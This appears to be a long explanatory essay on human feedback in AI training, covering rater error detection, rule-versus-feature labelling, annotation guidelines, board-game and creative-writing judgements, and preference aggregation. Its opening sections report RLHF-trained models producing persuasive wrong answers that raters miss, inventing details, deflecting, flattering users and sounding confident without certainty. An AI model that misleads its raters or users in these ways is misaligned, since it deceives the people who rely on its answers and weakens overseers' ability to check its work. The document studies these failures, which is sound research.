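In the reading task, raters caught 59% of wrong answers before RLHF and about 35% after RLHF with the reward model made for that task, so the average rater went from usually catching a wrong answer to usually missing it. If those rates applied equally to every wrong answer, a majority vote of 101 independent raters would have caught about 97% of wrong answers before training and less than 0.1% afterwards. Real answers vary in difficulty, so the actual change would be less extreme, but after training a large panel could easily have caught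 fewer wrong answers than a single rater.

Raters can agree with each other and still approve wrong answers. Hosking and colleagues generally took the most common of four ratings for each output, but the combined ratings still missed most of the errors. Training a reward model on more of these ratings would only make it reproduce the majority's mistakes more accurately.

About 40 of the 101 raters have found the error, so a developer could ask them to point it out instead of outvoting them. With just ten raters, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%. Someone then has to confirm the objection. If each rater also wrongly objected to 10% of sound answers, rejecting every answer that drew an objection would throw out about 65% of the sound ones. AI-written critiques can also help by giving people a specific flaw to check. None of this works for an error that nobody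 can spot, such as a misquotation when nobody has the story.

### Preferences used as an error detector

The Chatbot Arena data recorded which replies users liked better. Wen and colleagues used it to reward answers to questions that have a right answer, so they were relying on users' preferences to detect errors. This can work well on ordinary outputs, because people usually dislike mistakes they notice. But training makes some outputs more common, including ones with errors that this method misses.

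The penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used when training summaries makes it possible to calculate the size of this effect. With a reward of r − β × log(p/p₀), the best policy makes the probability of each output proportional to

p₀ × exp(r/β),

where p₀ is its probability before training. Suppose that a model's wrong answers are initially 90% plain errors, which each rater spots 95% of the time, and 10% persuasive errors, which each rater spots 40% of the time. If the persuasive errors score 1.1 higher and β is 0.5, training multiplies their odds relative to plain errors by exp(2.2), or about nine. Half of the wrong answers are now persuasive.

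Before the model is trained, one rater catches about 90 of every 100 wrong answers, and so does a majority vote of 101 raters. Afterwards, one rater catches about 68 and the majority only 51, though the raters are as good as before at spotting each kind of error. A developer who tested them on the old outputs would find that they caught 90% of wrong answers and would have no reason to expect this drop.

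Training also makes right answers more common if they score well, so the outcome depends partly on whether the model can find them. The missing stories matter so much because a model that can't read the relevant part of a story can do little to raise its score except argue better. With the whole story, it could also raise its score by answering correctly. If a developer can check answers mechanically, they can avoid the problem by rewarding correctness directly.

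An error that goes unnoticed doesn't necessarily spread. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models against two reward models, each of which gave higher scores for a different feature it could not verify. Models trained against one learned to invent specific details, and those trained against the other learned to deflect. Flattery, which the reward models neither detected nor favoured, persisted but did not grow. In the example above, persuasive errors spread because they score 1.1 higher, not merely because raters miss them. An assertive tone can supply that advantage. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models treat expressed confidence as a sign of quality, which encourages models to replace hedged answers with confident ones whether or not they are certain.

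### If the answers had been short stories

Suppose readers approve 41% of a model's short stories before training and 65% afterwards, and the only question is whether they like them. Raters approved wrong answers in the reading task at the same rates, but here the increase is a success. No story can be wrong, so a false positive rate has no meaning. If readers like the new stories more because the narrator is more confident, they haven't made a mistake. And if 40 of 101 readers dislike a story, they haven't found a flaw that the other 61 overlooked.

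Approval can be misleading even about taste. A reward model may predict readers' choices badly, as it did with jargon, and readers may later regret what they picked, as some users did after a ChatGPT update that flattered them. They may also not remember their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. A person who accepts a swapped choice is mistaken about which text they picked. The original record can show that mistake, but not which text they would prefer after more thought.

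## Two questions about the same item: rule violations and board games

A reading question and a short story differ in more than whether they have a right answer, so comparing them can't show how much a rater's judgment depends on the question asked. Several groups of researchers have isolated that effect by showing people the same photographs, posts or board games and changing only the question.

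### A large dog and a rule against large dogs

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule listed three features, and any one of them broke the rule. A dog, for instance, broke the pet code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

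One group of raters looked at a photograph or comment without seeing the rule and said whether it had each of the three features. The researchers counted a violation if a rater said yes to any of them. A second group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision. Logically, the two methods should give the same result, since anyone who thinks a dog is large should also think it breaks a rule against large dogs.

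The researchers recruited 3,373 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each dataset had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group judged every item. In all four datasets, the feature group's answers implied more violations than the rule group found.

| Dataset | Raters in the feature group | Raters in the rule group | Extra violations from the feature group (percentage points) |
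|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 439 | 601 | under 8 |
| Meals | 241 | 262 | 15 to 20 |
| Pets | 402 | 573 | 15 to 20 |
| Comments | 268 | 258 | under 8 |

These averages are reliable because each covers 2,000 items, but the results for single items are more uneven. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 37.8% of the meals, and on 63.3% of the meals that had divided the feature group. They did so on only 3.5% of the comments, no more than chance would produce at the researchers' 5% threshold. The researchers also chose items that arguably showed at least one of the features, so the gaps might be smaller for the meals a school usually sees or the dogs a landlord does.

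### Leniency, purpose or discretion

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that the rule group leaned toward finding no violation in close cases. Wrongly finding a violation could harm the dog's owner, while wrongly calling a dog large is only a descriptive error.

A simple calculation shows how this could change a verdict. Let p be the probability, in the rater's view, that the dog is large. Let K be the cost of wrongly finding a violation and L the cost of missing a real one. Finding a violation has an expected cost of (1 − p)K, and letting the dog pass has an expected cost of pL, so the rater should find a violation only if

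p > K/(K + L).

If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false accusation is twice as bad, the threshold rises to about 67%. A rater who is 60% sure that the dog is large would then tick "large" in the feature group but let the dog pass in the rule group, with the same belief in both cases.

Both groups were making correctness judgements, because nobody asked whether they liked the dog or the rule. But deciding how bad each mistake would be is a value judgement. People's values can therefore affect their answer to a factual question even when they are trying to answer it accurately.

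Raters may also read the rule in light of its purpose. A tall but placid greyhound might seem fine in a small flat even if it counts as "large". To test whether the rule group just had more context, the researchers told a third group what the features were for, such as judging whether dogs "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". This group didn't see the rule, and its answers still differed from the rule group's. For meals and pets, its answers did not differ significantly from the original feature group's. Knowing the purpose therefore didn't close the gap, although people may pay more attention to a purpose when they make the decision themselves.

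Raters may also have thought that the rule left borderline cases to them. "Large" has no exact limit, and on Hart's account an official has to choose in the uncertain cases that such a word creates. If raters had openly made exceptions, they would probably have marked a dog as large and still judged that it didn't break the rule. But for 11 of the 12 features, the rule group was less likely to report the feature in the first place. Either they used a different threshold for "large", or they adjusted their reasons to fit a verdict they had already reached.

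The gap could also come partly from asking three questions instead of one. If a rater wrongly says yes to each absent feature 5% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one false yes is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The lower rates for individual features suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, but they don't settle it, because a rater who has just said "no violation" may feel bound to say no to the features as well. In a smaller check, the verdict showed no significant difference when raters were asked about the features first, or when they were asked whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it.

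Leniency, discretion and attention to purpose can all reduce the number of violations raters find, so this design can't distinguish between them. A further experiment could vary the penalty. Lenient raters should find fewer violations when the penalty is eviction than when it is a reminder. The experiment could also include items that obey a rule's wording but defeat its purpose, such as a very salty meal with plenty of vegetables. Raters who follow the purpose might call that meal a violation, but lenient raters would have no reason to.

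### Models trained on the two sets of labels

The researchers trained image and text models on each group's labels, then tested them on new items against the rule group's verdicts. In all four datasets, the models trained on the feature group's labels were less accurate and more often reported violations that the rule group had not found. On average, using the feature group's labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20–40% random errors to the training labels or removing 50–95% of the training data. For comments, switching to the rule group's labels raised accuracy by 5.54%, compared with 2.12% for switching to a larger model, although results varied a lot between training runs.

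These figures treat the rule group's verdicts as correct. That is reasonable if the goal is to reproduce the decisions people would make applying the rule. But if the building's owners meant the rule strictly and the raters were too lenient, a model that matches the raters repeats their mistakes. We can't tell from the experiment which group was closer to the truth, because nobody weighed the dogs or measured the sugar in the meals.

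The result also points to a risk in Coyne's advice to split a rating into separate questions. A developer who combines the answers with a formula may get a verdict that the same rater would have rejected if asked directly.

### Personal views and written criteria

Balagopalan and colleagues varied whether raters judged an item's features or whether it broke a rule, while Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, varied whose standard the raters applied. Under *descriptive* guidelines, raters are invited to give their own views, so the labels work like survey answers. Under *prescriptive* guidelines, all raters are asked to apply one written standard, as a social media company needs when it trains a model to enforce its content policy. Neither approach is better in general, but the researchers argue that a developer should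 choose one, because labels collected without that choice are neither a proper record of people's views nor a consistent application of a policy.

Sixty people, in three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines and an instruction to disregard their own feelings. The third group answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition of hate speech.

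| Guidelines | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Detailed criteria | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

*Fleiss' kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Raters often agree by chance when one label is much more common than the other. In the first group, chance alone would give about 67% agreement, so 73.90% is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

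The third group had a definition and a question about criteria, but its members agreed no more than people giving personal opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them. The third group was probably still relying on personal views. Asking for an objective answer therefore doesn't make raters use a common standard if the standard leaves most of the decision to them.

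Röttger and colleagues chose posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary posts. The second group's agreement also doesn't show that the criteria were good. Its raters could be right or wrong about whether a post met the criteria, but someone first had to decide what the criteria should be.

### Fourteen raters against six

Suppose 14 of 20 raters call a post hateful. If they were asked whether they personally find it hateful, the split shows how opinion divides, as a vote between two poems would, and keeping only the majority label would discard that information. Röttger and colleagues say that representing a population's views takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per post.

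If the raters were asked whether the post meets written criteria that clearly cover it, either six or fourteen of them have made a mistake. The developers should retrain the raters, ask an expert to correct the labels, or rewrite a confusing guideline. If the criteria don't cover the post, the raters' votes can't reveal the correct label, because the developers still have to decide what they want.

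Disagreement is therefore noise under prescriptive guidelines and information under descriptive ones, but even a survey of opinions contains some noise. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), Kraus and Kroll argue that not every answer to a subjective question is valid, because people get tired or misread the task. They place tasks on a scale from those about things anyone can observe, such as how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, to those that draw on a person's beliefs and experience, such as identifying sexist language. Guidelines can define the tasks in the middle well, but some real ambiguity remains, as when labelling an unclear image. Kraus and Kroll recommend using clear instructions, practice rounds and short sessions to remove as much noise as possible, so that the remaining disagreement is more likely to reflect people's views.

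Pursuing agreement for its own sake can also produce misleading labels. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were, using definitions designed to make raters agree. The raters agreed, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The labels may have been correct under the definitions, but they were a poor guide to what viewers would call violent.

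### A fair game and a fun one

Rule violations and hate speech both involve vague words. Board games show the contrast between correctness and preference more clearly, because a computer can often calculate who should win but not whether a particular person will enjoy playing.

For *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 121 two-player games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe. The variants changed the board size, the number of pieces needed in a row, or the rules for one player. One group of 238 people judged how each game was likely to end, and another 246 judged how fun it was. Nobody played the games before judging them, and about 20 people answered each question about each game.

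The first group estimated w, the chance that the first player would win if the game wasn't a draw, and d, the chance of a draw. The researchers combined these into an expected payoff for the first player, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win:

payoff = (1 − d)(2w − 1).

If w is 0.7 and d is 0.2, the payoff is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32, a moderate advantage for the first player. A fair game has a payoff of 0. For 78 of the games, the researchers could compute or closely estimate the payoff under the best possible play.

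The second group rated each game from 0 (the least fun of its kind) to 100 (the most fun) and could define fun as they liked. The highest-rated game was played on a five-by-five board, and a player who got three in a row lost.

To see how consistent the answers were, the researchers split the raters in half and compared the two halves' average ratings for each game. R², the share of the variation in one half's averages that the other half's averages account for, was 0.82 for payoff and 0.60 for fun. Averaging hides differences between individuals. If each half had about ten ratings per game, the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates the consistency of an average to that of a single rating, implies that two individuals' payoff estimates would correlate at about 0.49 and their fun ratings at only about 0.26.

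People therefore disagreed more about fun, but taste can't explain all of the difference. Some may have rated how challenging a game looked and others how quickly it would end. The ratings also combined preference with prediction, since someone who expects to enjoy a game may play it and find that they don't.

Some of the agreement about fun came from features of the games themselves. The researchers simulated novices playing each game and estimated how balanced it was, how much it rewarded thinking, and how long it lasted. Together, these estimates predicted the average fun ratings with an R² of 0.57, almost as well as one half of the raters' scores predicted the other half's.

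### Better at the game, less like people

*Evaluating Language Models’ Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to language models and collected 20 answers per model for each game. The researchers compared the models' payoff estimates with people's and with the computed payoffs. An estimate counted as accurate if it fell within 0.5 of the computed payoff. The figures below include four of OpenAI's models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (released in 2025).

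| Who estimated the payoff | R² with the computed payoff | Accurate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.62 | 69% |
| GPT-4, reasoning in writing first | 0.38 | 59% |
| o1 | 0.50 | 72% |
| o3 | 0.71 | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 88% |

From GPT-4 to o3, the models' estimates moved closer to both the computed payoffs and people's estimates. From o3 to GPT-5, they moved even closer to the computed payoffs but further from people's estimates. This rise and fall in agreement with people is the non-monotonic pattern the researchers report. On a task with a right answer, matching people is at first a sign of progress, but a model that surpasses people has to disagree with them where they are wrong.

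One of the games is tic-tac-toe on the usual board, except that the first player places two pieces on the opening turn. That player can always win by taking the centre and the top left corner, which forces the opponent to block at the bottom right. The first player then takes the top middle, threatening to complete two lines at once, and the opponent can block only one. GPT-5 gave this game a payoff of 1, which is correct for perfect play, while people gave it 0.54 on average.

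But the people may not have been wrong, because the question asked what would happen if both players played "reasonably", and a reasonable beginner could miss the winning move. When 302 people played a selection of the games for the first time, the earlier group's estimates predicted the results about as well as the researchers' simulation of novices, which had an R² of 0.72. How a game ends under perfect play and how it ends between beginners are both matters of fact, but the answers are different.

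To test the effect of the word "reasonable", the researchers asked some models about "optimal" play instead. With that wording, o3's estimates came about as close to the computed payoffs as GPT-5's, which barely improved. GPT-5 had apparently been estimating optimal play all along, so its answers may have differed from people's partly because it did not answer the question about reasonable players.

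When judging how fun a game was, models that reasoned before answering generally matched people better than models that gave a number straight away, but more advanced models did not consistently do better than less advanced ones. There was no computed answer for the models to converge on, and they didn't always consider the same things. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the share of answers that mentioned a game's balance ranged from about 48% to 86%.

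An average can also be a poor target. For one game, people's fun ratings formed two clusters, which most models failed to reproduce. If half the raters give a game 20 and the other half give it 80, a model that answers 50 matches the average but no rater's view. For a payoff question, the same answer might be a sensible compromise between two groups that made opposite mistakes.

### How far a question can separate the two

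These experiments show that wording can change which standard people apply, but only if it tells them enough about that standard. The size of the effect also depends on the material. Asking about the rule instead of the features made more difference for meals and pets than for clothing and comments, even though both kinds of question were factual.

No single figure measures the difference between judging correctness and judging preference, because percentage points, kappa and correlations measure different things. Different people also answered the two questions in each experiment. Random assignment or large groups can make the averages comparable, but they can't show how one person's view of the facts relates to what that person wants.

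An experiment could come closer by using items with measured properties and asking each rater several questions. A rater might estimate a dog's weight, decide whether it breaks a 20-kilogram limit, and say whether they would want it living next door. Weighing the dog would reveal a wrong estimate. A rater who correctly puts the dog at 22 kilograms and still finds no violation is being lenient or making an exception. The answer about living next door would show what the rater wants, which weighing the dog could not prove wrong.

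## Creative writing: when readers' tastes differ

It seems that a person can hardly be wrong about which poem they enjoy, and Lambert says that developers "reach for" preferences "when there is no right answer". Yet researchers measure how accurately AI models judge creative writing, critics say that some readers have better taste than others, and developers combine the choices of readers who disagree into a single score. All of them have to decide what would make such a judgement wrong.

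### Pairs with the mistakes removed

Reward models can do well on many tests by spotting mistakes. To test how well they judge writing with few mistakes, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench, which they describe in *Beyond Correctness*. It contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres, including fiction, poetry and scripts. Twenty AI models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the instructions. Annotators then scored the rest for quality, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by at least a point and whose lengths did not differ greatly.

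Four standard reward models, which output a score directly, picked the higher-scored text in 52.7% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Ying and colleagues contrast this with the 95% that reward models reach on RewardBench, which focuses on safety violations, factual errors and following instructions. They conclude that current RLHF mainly teaches models to detect errors.

The researchers also tested three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The best one agreed with the annotators on 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese pairs, but the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Written reasoning alone can't explain the best result. Fourteen general-purpose language models averaged 53.9% when asked to choose the better text, and those that reasoned at length did no better than the others. All the models date from 2025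 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

One of the standard models reached 62.6% on the English pairs, far above what chance would produce over 1,200 pairs, so the group's average doesn't represent every model. Two others have identical published English results in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error, but leaving one of them out would raise the average only to about 53.5%.

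Results also varied widely by genre. One standard reward model scored 61.5% on Chinese role-playing and 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Ying and colleagues take such differences as a sign that models rely on superficial cues that work in one genre and fail in another. Some of the differences may be due to chance. Almost all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that there were only eleven pairs and that this model got two right. Random guessing would score that low about 3% of the time, and the researchers calculated more than 300 scores of this kind.

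Chance is a less likely explanation for the English scripts. Thirteen of the fourteen general-purpose models scored below 50%, and three of them agreed with the annotators on only about 4 pairs out of 23. Random choices would have produced scores on both sides of 50%. The models apparently shared a preference that the annotators didn't have, at least for this small set of scripts.

### Two votes out of three

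Eleven annotators decided which text in each pair was better. They first had eight hours of training, which included scoring 50 practice examples and discussing their disagreements. They gave a text 3 points if it was creative enough to publish, 2 if it was competent but predictable, 1 if it was formulaic and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The researchers accepted a pair if at least two out of three annotators agreed on which text was better. A model's "accuracy" is the share of accepted pairs in which it picks the text that those annotators chose.

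Which text these annotators scored higher is a matter of fact, so a model that tries to predict their verdict can be wrong. But a reader who prefers the other text, as one of the three annotators sometimes did, hasn't made a mistake. If every pair had split two to one, the annotators would have matched the group's verdict only 67% of the time on average, and a model that scored 62.6% would have been almost as accurate as they were. The annotators probably agreed more often than that, but a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how often they disagreed.

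A dissenting choice is therefore incorrect only as a prediction of what the annotators chose. Ying and colleagues go further when they say that low-scoring models can't reliably assess creative quality, which treats the annotators' taste as the truth about the writing. A reward model might also score near 50% because it learned from raters with different tastes, and the test can't distinguish such a model from one that can't judge style at all.

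The annotators were also told to judge whether a text followed its instructions and, for non-fiction, whether its facts and quotations were accurate, so they weren't judging taste alone. The automatic filter may have missed some texts that failed on these points. Length may have mattered too. The better-scored English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians were closer, at about 962 and 792. Testing a program that always picks the longer text would show how much of the best model's 81.8% could come from length.

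Another way to test a reward model is to measure how well it predicts the share of people who would prefer each answer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three annotators estimate, for 150 pairs of answers, how many people out of ten would prefer each one. An annotator who liked answer A could still estimate that only two people in ten would agree. The reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates for questions with one right answer, such as the capital of France, but only 0.57 for questions with several acceptable answers, such as the best season of the year.

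To improve the second figure, Padmakumar and colleagues asked a language model to choose between each pair of training answers ten times. They then calculated a margin,

m = |votes for A − 5|/5.

A vote of 10–0 gives a margin of 1, a vote of 7–3 gives 0.4, and an even split gives 0. The larger the margin, the further apart training pushed the reward model's two scores. The correlation rose to 0.63 for questions with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 for the rest. The gain is modest, and the annotators were only guessing what the public would say.

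### Liking a poem and guessing who wrote it

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery asked people who seldom read poetry a question of fact and a question of taste. They chose poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American writer Dorothea Lasky, and had ChatGPT 3.5 write imitations. In the first experiment, 1,634 people guessed whether a person or an AI had written each poem. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

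In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems on seven-point scales. They gave the AI poems about one point more for overall quality, and every AI poem had a higher average than any of the five human ones. Porter and Machery argue that people found the AI poems easier to follow, liked them more, and took their own liking as a sign that a person had written them. When people in the first experiment explained their guesses, they complained 144 times that a human poem didn't make sense and 29 times that an AI poem didn't.

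People's beliefs about the author also affected how much they liked a poem. The researchers told one group that AI had written all ten poems and another group that human poets had. The first group's ratings were about 0.8 points lower. Each group was misinformed about half the poems, so some sincere ratings rested partly on a false belief, and correcting that belief might change them.

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the computer scientist Davis (2024) disputed the idea that nobody can tell the two kinds of poem apart. He found that nearly all the imitations used the same few forms. Anyone who attributed to ChatGPT every sonnet in Shakespeare's form, every single couplet and every poem in four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB would be right about 88% of the time. The participants could have learned to answer the factual question from a few examples.

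Davis also thinks the imitations are bad, and quotes one in which art "helps us to cope and to cope". He compares a real Whitman poem with an imitation and calls the real one's superiority "close to being an objective truth", since one could devise measurable criteria by which it is richer and more sophisticated. Yet he adds that preferring the cheerful, shallow imitation may be perfectly reasonable. These claims are compatible because counting words can show which poem has the richer vocabulary, but not that a reader ought to want a rich vocabulary.

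Poetry lovers can also disagree with the critics. Davis recalls an experiment from the 1920s in which the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the authors' names. The students responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne, while some praised a poem by Alfred Noyes that George Orwell later called "completely spurious bombast". Orwell had no doubt that most of them would have admired Donne's sonnet if they had seen his name on it.

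### Writers and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) studied prose and, unlike Porter and Machery, compared general readers with experts. The experts were 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, and the general readers were 516 people with college degrees. The writers and three AI models produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Both groups then chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which.

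Some of the AI passages came from models given only instructions and sample passages. Others came from versions of GPT-4o trained further on one author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage as the better written.

| Readers | AI with instructions and samples | AI trained on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | about 57% | 70% |

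Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results mainly as odds ratios, which make the differences look larger. Their odds ratio equals (p/(1 − p))², where p is the share of choices that went to the AI passage. For general readers in the last column, a ratio of 5.42 corresponds to 70%. The percentages in the first column come from ratios of 0.13 and 1.82.

The disagreement in the first column would be a problem for a developer who wanted a single reward model. A model trained on the writers' choices would learn to score the human passages higher, while one trained on the general readers' choices would learn to score them lower, and each would predict its own raters' choices reasonably well.

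The writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On the first kind of AI passage, their Fleiss' kappa for writing quality was 0.41, while the general readers' was 0.08, barely above chance. The writers may have seen which passage was better while the general readers guessed, but they may also have learned to like the same things in similar programmes. They had also written the human passages, and although none of them judged their own work, they may have favoured the style they share.

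The writers tended to dislike passages that looked machine-like to detection software. Among the stylistic features the researchers measured, the density of clichés explained about 16% of this link. After the additional training, clichés no longer had a clear effect, the software flagged only 3% of the passages, and the writers came to prefer the AI's writing. So they had apparently been objecting to something in the prose rather than to machine writing in itself.

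In a separate question, readers saw the original author's passage and chose the imitation that was closer to it in style. This question seems more factual than the one about quality, because readers can compare the imitations with the original. The writers agreed more about style than about quality for the first kind of AI passage (a kappa of 0.58 against 0.41), but more about quality for the second kind (0.67 against 0.54). High agreement therefore doesn't reliably show that a question has a right answer.

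### The key in the barrel

If trained writers notice clichés that other readers overlook, their taste may be better as well as different. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave arguments for and against this idea in *Of the Standard of Taste*.

The case against a standard of taste is that "All sentiment is right". An opinion about a matter of fact concerns something outside the mind, so only one of a thousand different opinions is true. A feeling of pleasure refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people can feel differently about the same poem without any of them being mistaken. On this view, looking for the real beauty of a poem is as pointless as looking for the real sweetness of a food that tastes sweet to one person and bitter to another.

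Hume accepted that beauty is not a quality in things themselves, but he didn't think all tastes were equal. He observed that people stop believing in the equality of tastes as soon as someone ranks a minor poet such as John Ogilby with Milton. To explain how one judge can be better than another, he retold a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom.

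The key proves that the two men had detected something real. Hume argued that good critics likewise notice small qualities in writing that are naturally suited to please or displease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* lists his five requirements for such critics: good sense, delicate feeling, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Hume took their joint verdict as the standard of taste. He also advised reading a work more than once, because a "flutter or hurry of thought" confuses the first impression. Raters who choose between two stories in a minute or so may be judging only on that first impression.

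But finding the key doesn't settle whether it made the wine worse, since someone could taste the iron and enjoy it. Hume expected to win over a bad critic by showing that a general principle of good writing, which the critic already accepts in other cases, also applies to the case in dispute. That works on a reader who dislikes clichés and has failed to notice some, but not on one who notices them all and finds them comforting.

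Some philosophers have accused Hume of arguing in a circle, by defining good art as what true judges approve and true judges as people who can recognise good art. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, replies that Hume has a way of identifying good art that doesn't depend on the judges' verdict. Hume points to Homer, who still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years after pleasing them in Athens and Rome. Whether a book has lasted that long is a question of fact, but this test can't be used on a story that a model has just written.

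Good judges may also disagree. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024), a more recent reading of the essay, holds that their joint verdict sets the standard because it includes differences for which nobody is to blame, and that the judges don't have to converge. A developer who followed this reading would record how good judges differ, as they would for raters whose disagreement is informative.

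Hume makes a good case for asking experienced readers what is in a text, since they can point out a borrowed plot or a tired metaphor that others missed. His argument gives developers much less reason to train a model on experts' tastes when its stories are for non-experts whose preferences don't change after they hear the criticism.

### A majority for plain prose

When developers combine the choices of many readers, they usually train a single reward model whose input doesn't identify who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. A reader's taste is one example. The paper describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students about applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to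 read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This harms the poorer students far more than it benefits the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by *Borda count* if data is unlimited and every pair of outputs is equally likely to be compared. Borda count is a voting rule that ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives, regardless of how strongly they prefer it.

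Suppose 60% of readers slightly prefer plain prose and 40% strongly prefer ornate prose.

| Readers | Value of plain prose | Value of ornate prose |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Plain prose wins 60% of comparisons, so its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even though readers on average get much more out of ornate prose. Reinforcement learning then exaggerates this lead. With the penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries (β = 0.05), a lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds of plain prose by 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000, so the model writes almost nothing else.

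More comparisons wouldn't help. Suppose instead that the 40% value plain prose at 0.5 and ornate at 0.6. Every reader makes the same choices as before, but the averages are now 0.56 for plain and 0.54 for ornate, so plain prose is the better choice. The two cases produce identical data, so no method can distinguish them from the comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this result in general and warn developers not to treat learned scores as average values.

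The outcome can also depend on what else is in the data. For example, the data might also include a third style, experimental prose, which the 60% like least and the 40% rank between ornate and plain. Plain prose still gets 60% of the votes against each of the other styles, so it averages 60%. Ornate prose gets 40% against plain and 100% against experimental, an average of 70%. Ornate prose now scores higher than plain prose, even though no reader has changed their preference between the two.

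The readers who like plain prose could reverse this by lying. If they claimed to prefer experimental prose to ornate, the average for ornate would fall to 40% and plain prose would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have this incentive to misreport their preferences. A false report is clearly an error in data about taste, because the label no longer records what the reader likes.

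To maximise the average value instead, developers would have to find out how strongly people feel, and one person's 1.0 may not mean the same as another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the example, a simpler solution is to ask readers which style they want. Giving each group its favourite yields an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.76, more than either style alone.

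To find out whether such groups exist, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible values for each text instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters had picked the more helpful chatbot reply and others the more harmless one. In one version of the method, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in value when the model was trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness data, and 53% when it was trained on both. The drop showed that the raters had used different standards, even though the model's input did not include that information.

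This method can't show why people differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count irrational and careless choices as hidden context, so a wide range of values may come from readers with two different tastes or from readers who share one taste but make many mistakes.

### Writing the standard down

Developers can also state what they want in a rubric and train a model on that. In rubric-based training, which became common in 2025 and 2026, a grader, usually another AI model, checks an output against each criterion on the list. A simple version of the reward is

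reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ),

where each c is 1 if the output meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the weight of that criterion.

Checking a criterion can be a correctness judgement. Lambert's example is a request to describe the ocean entirely in lowercase letters, which a short program can check. One of the writing tasks in WritingPreferenceBench asks for a poem about an old refrigerator in a grandmother's kitchen that begins with sensory details and uses devices such as metaphor. A grader who overlooks the poem's only metaphor has made a mistake, and someone can point to the line. It is harder to say when a grader is wrong about whether the poem is original, because "original" is a vague word and readers know different poems.

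The annotators' guidelines for scripts in WritingPreferenceBench asked about stage directions, sound effects and props. Whether a script includes these is a fact that annotators can check, but choosing them as criteria is a matter of taste. Anyone who likes bare dialogue will disagree with the guidelines, however carefully they read the script.

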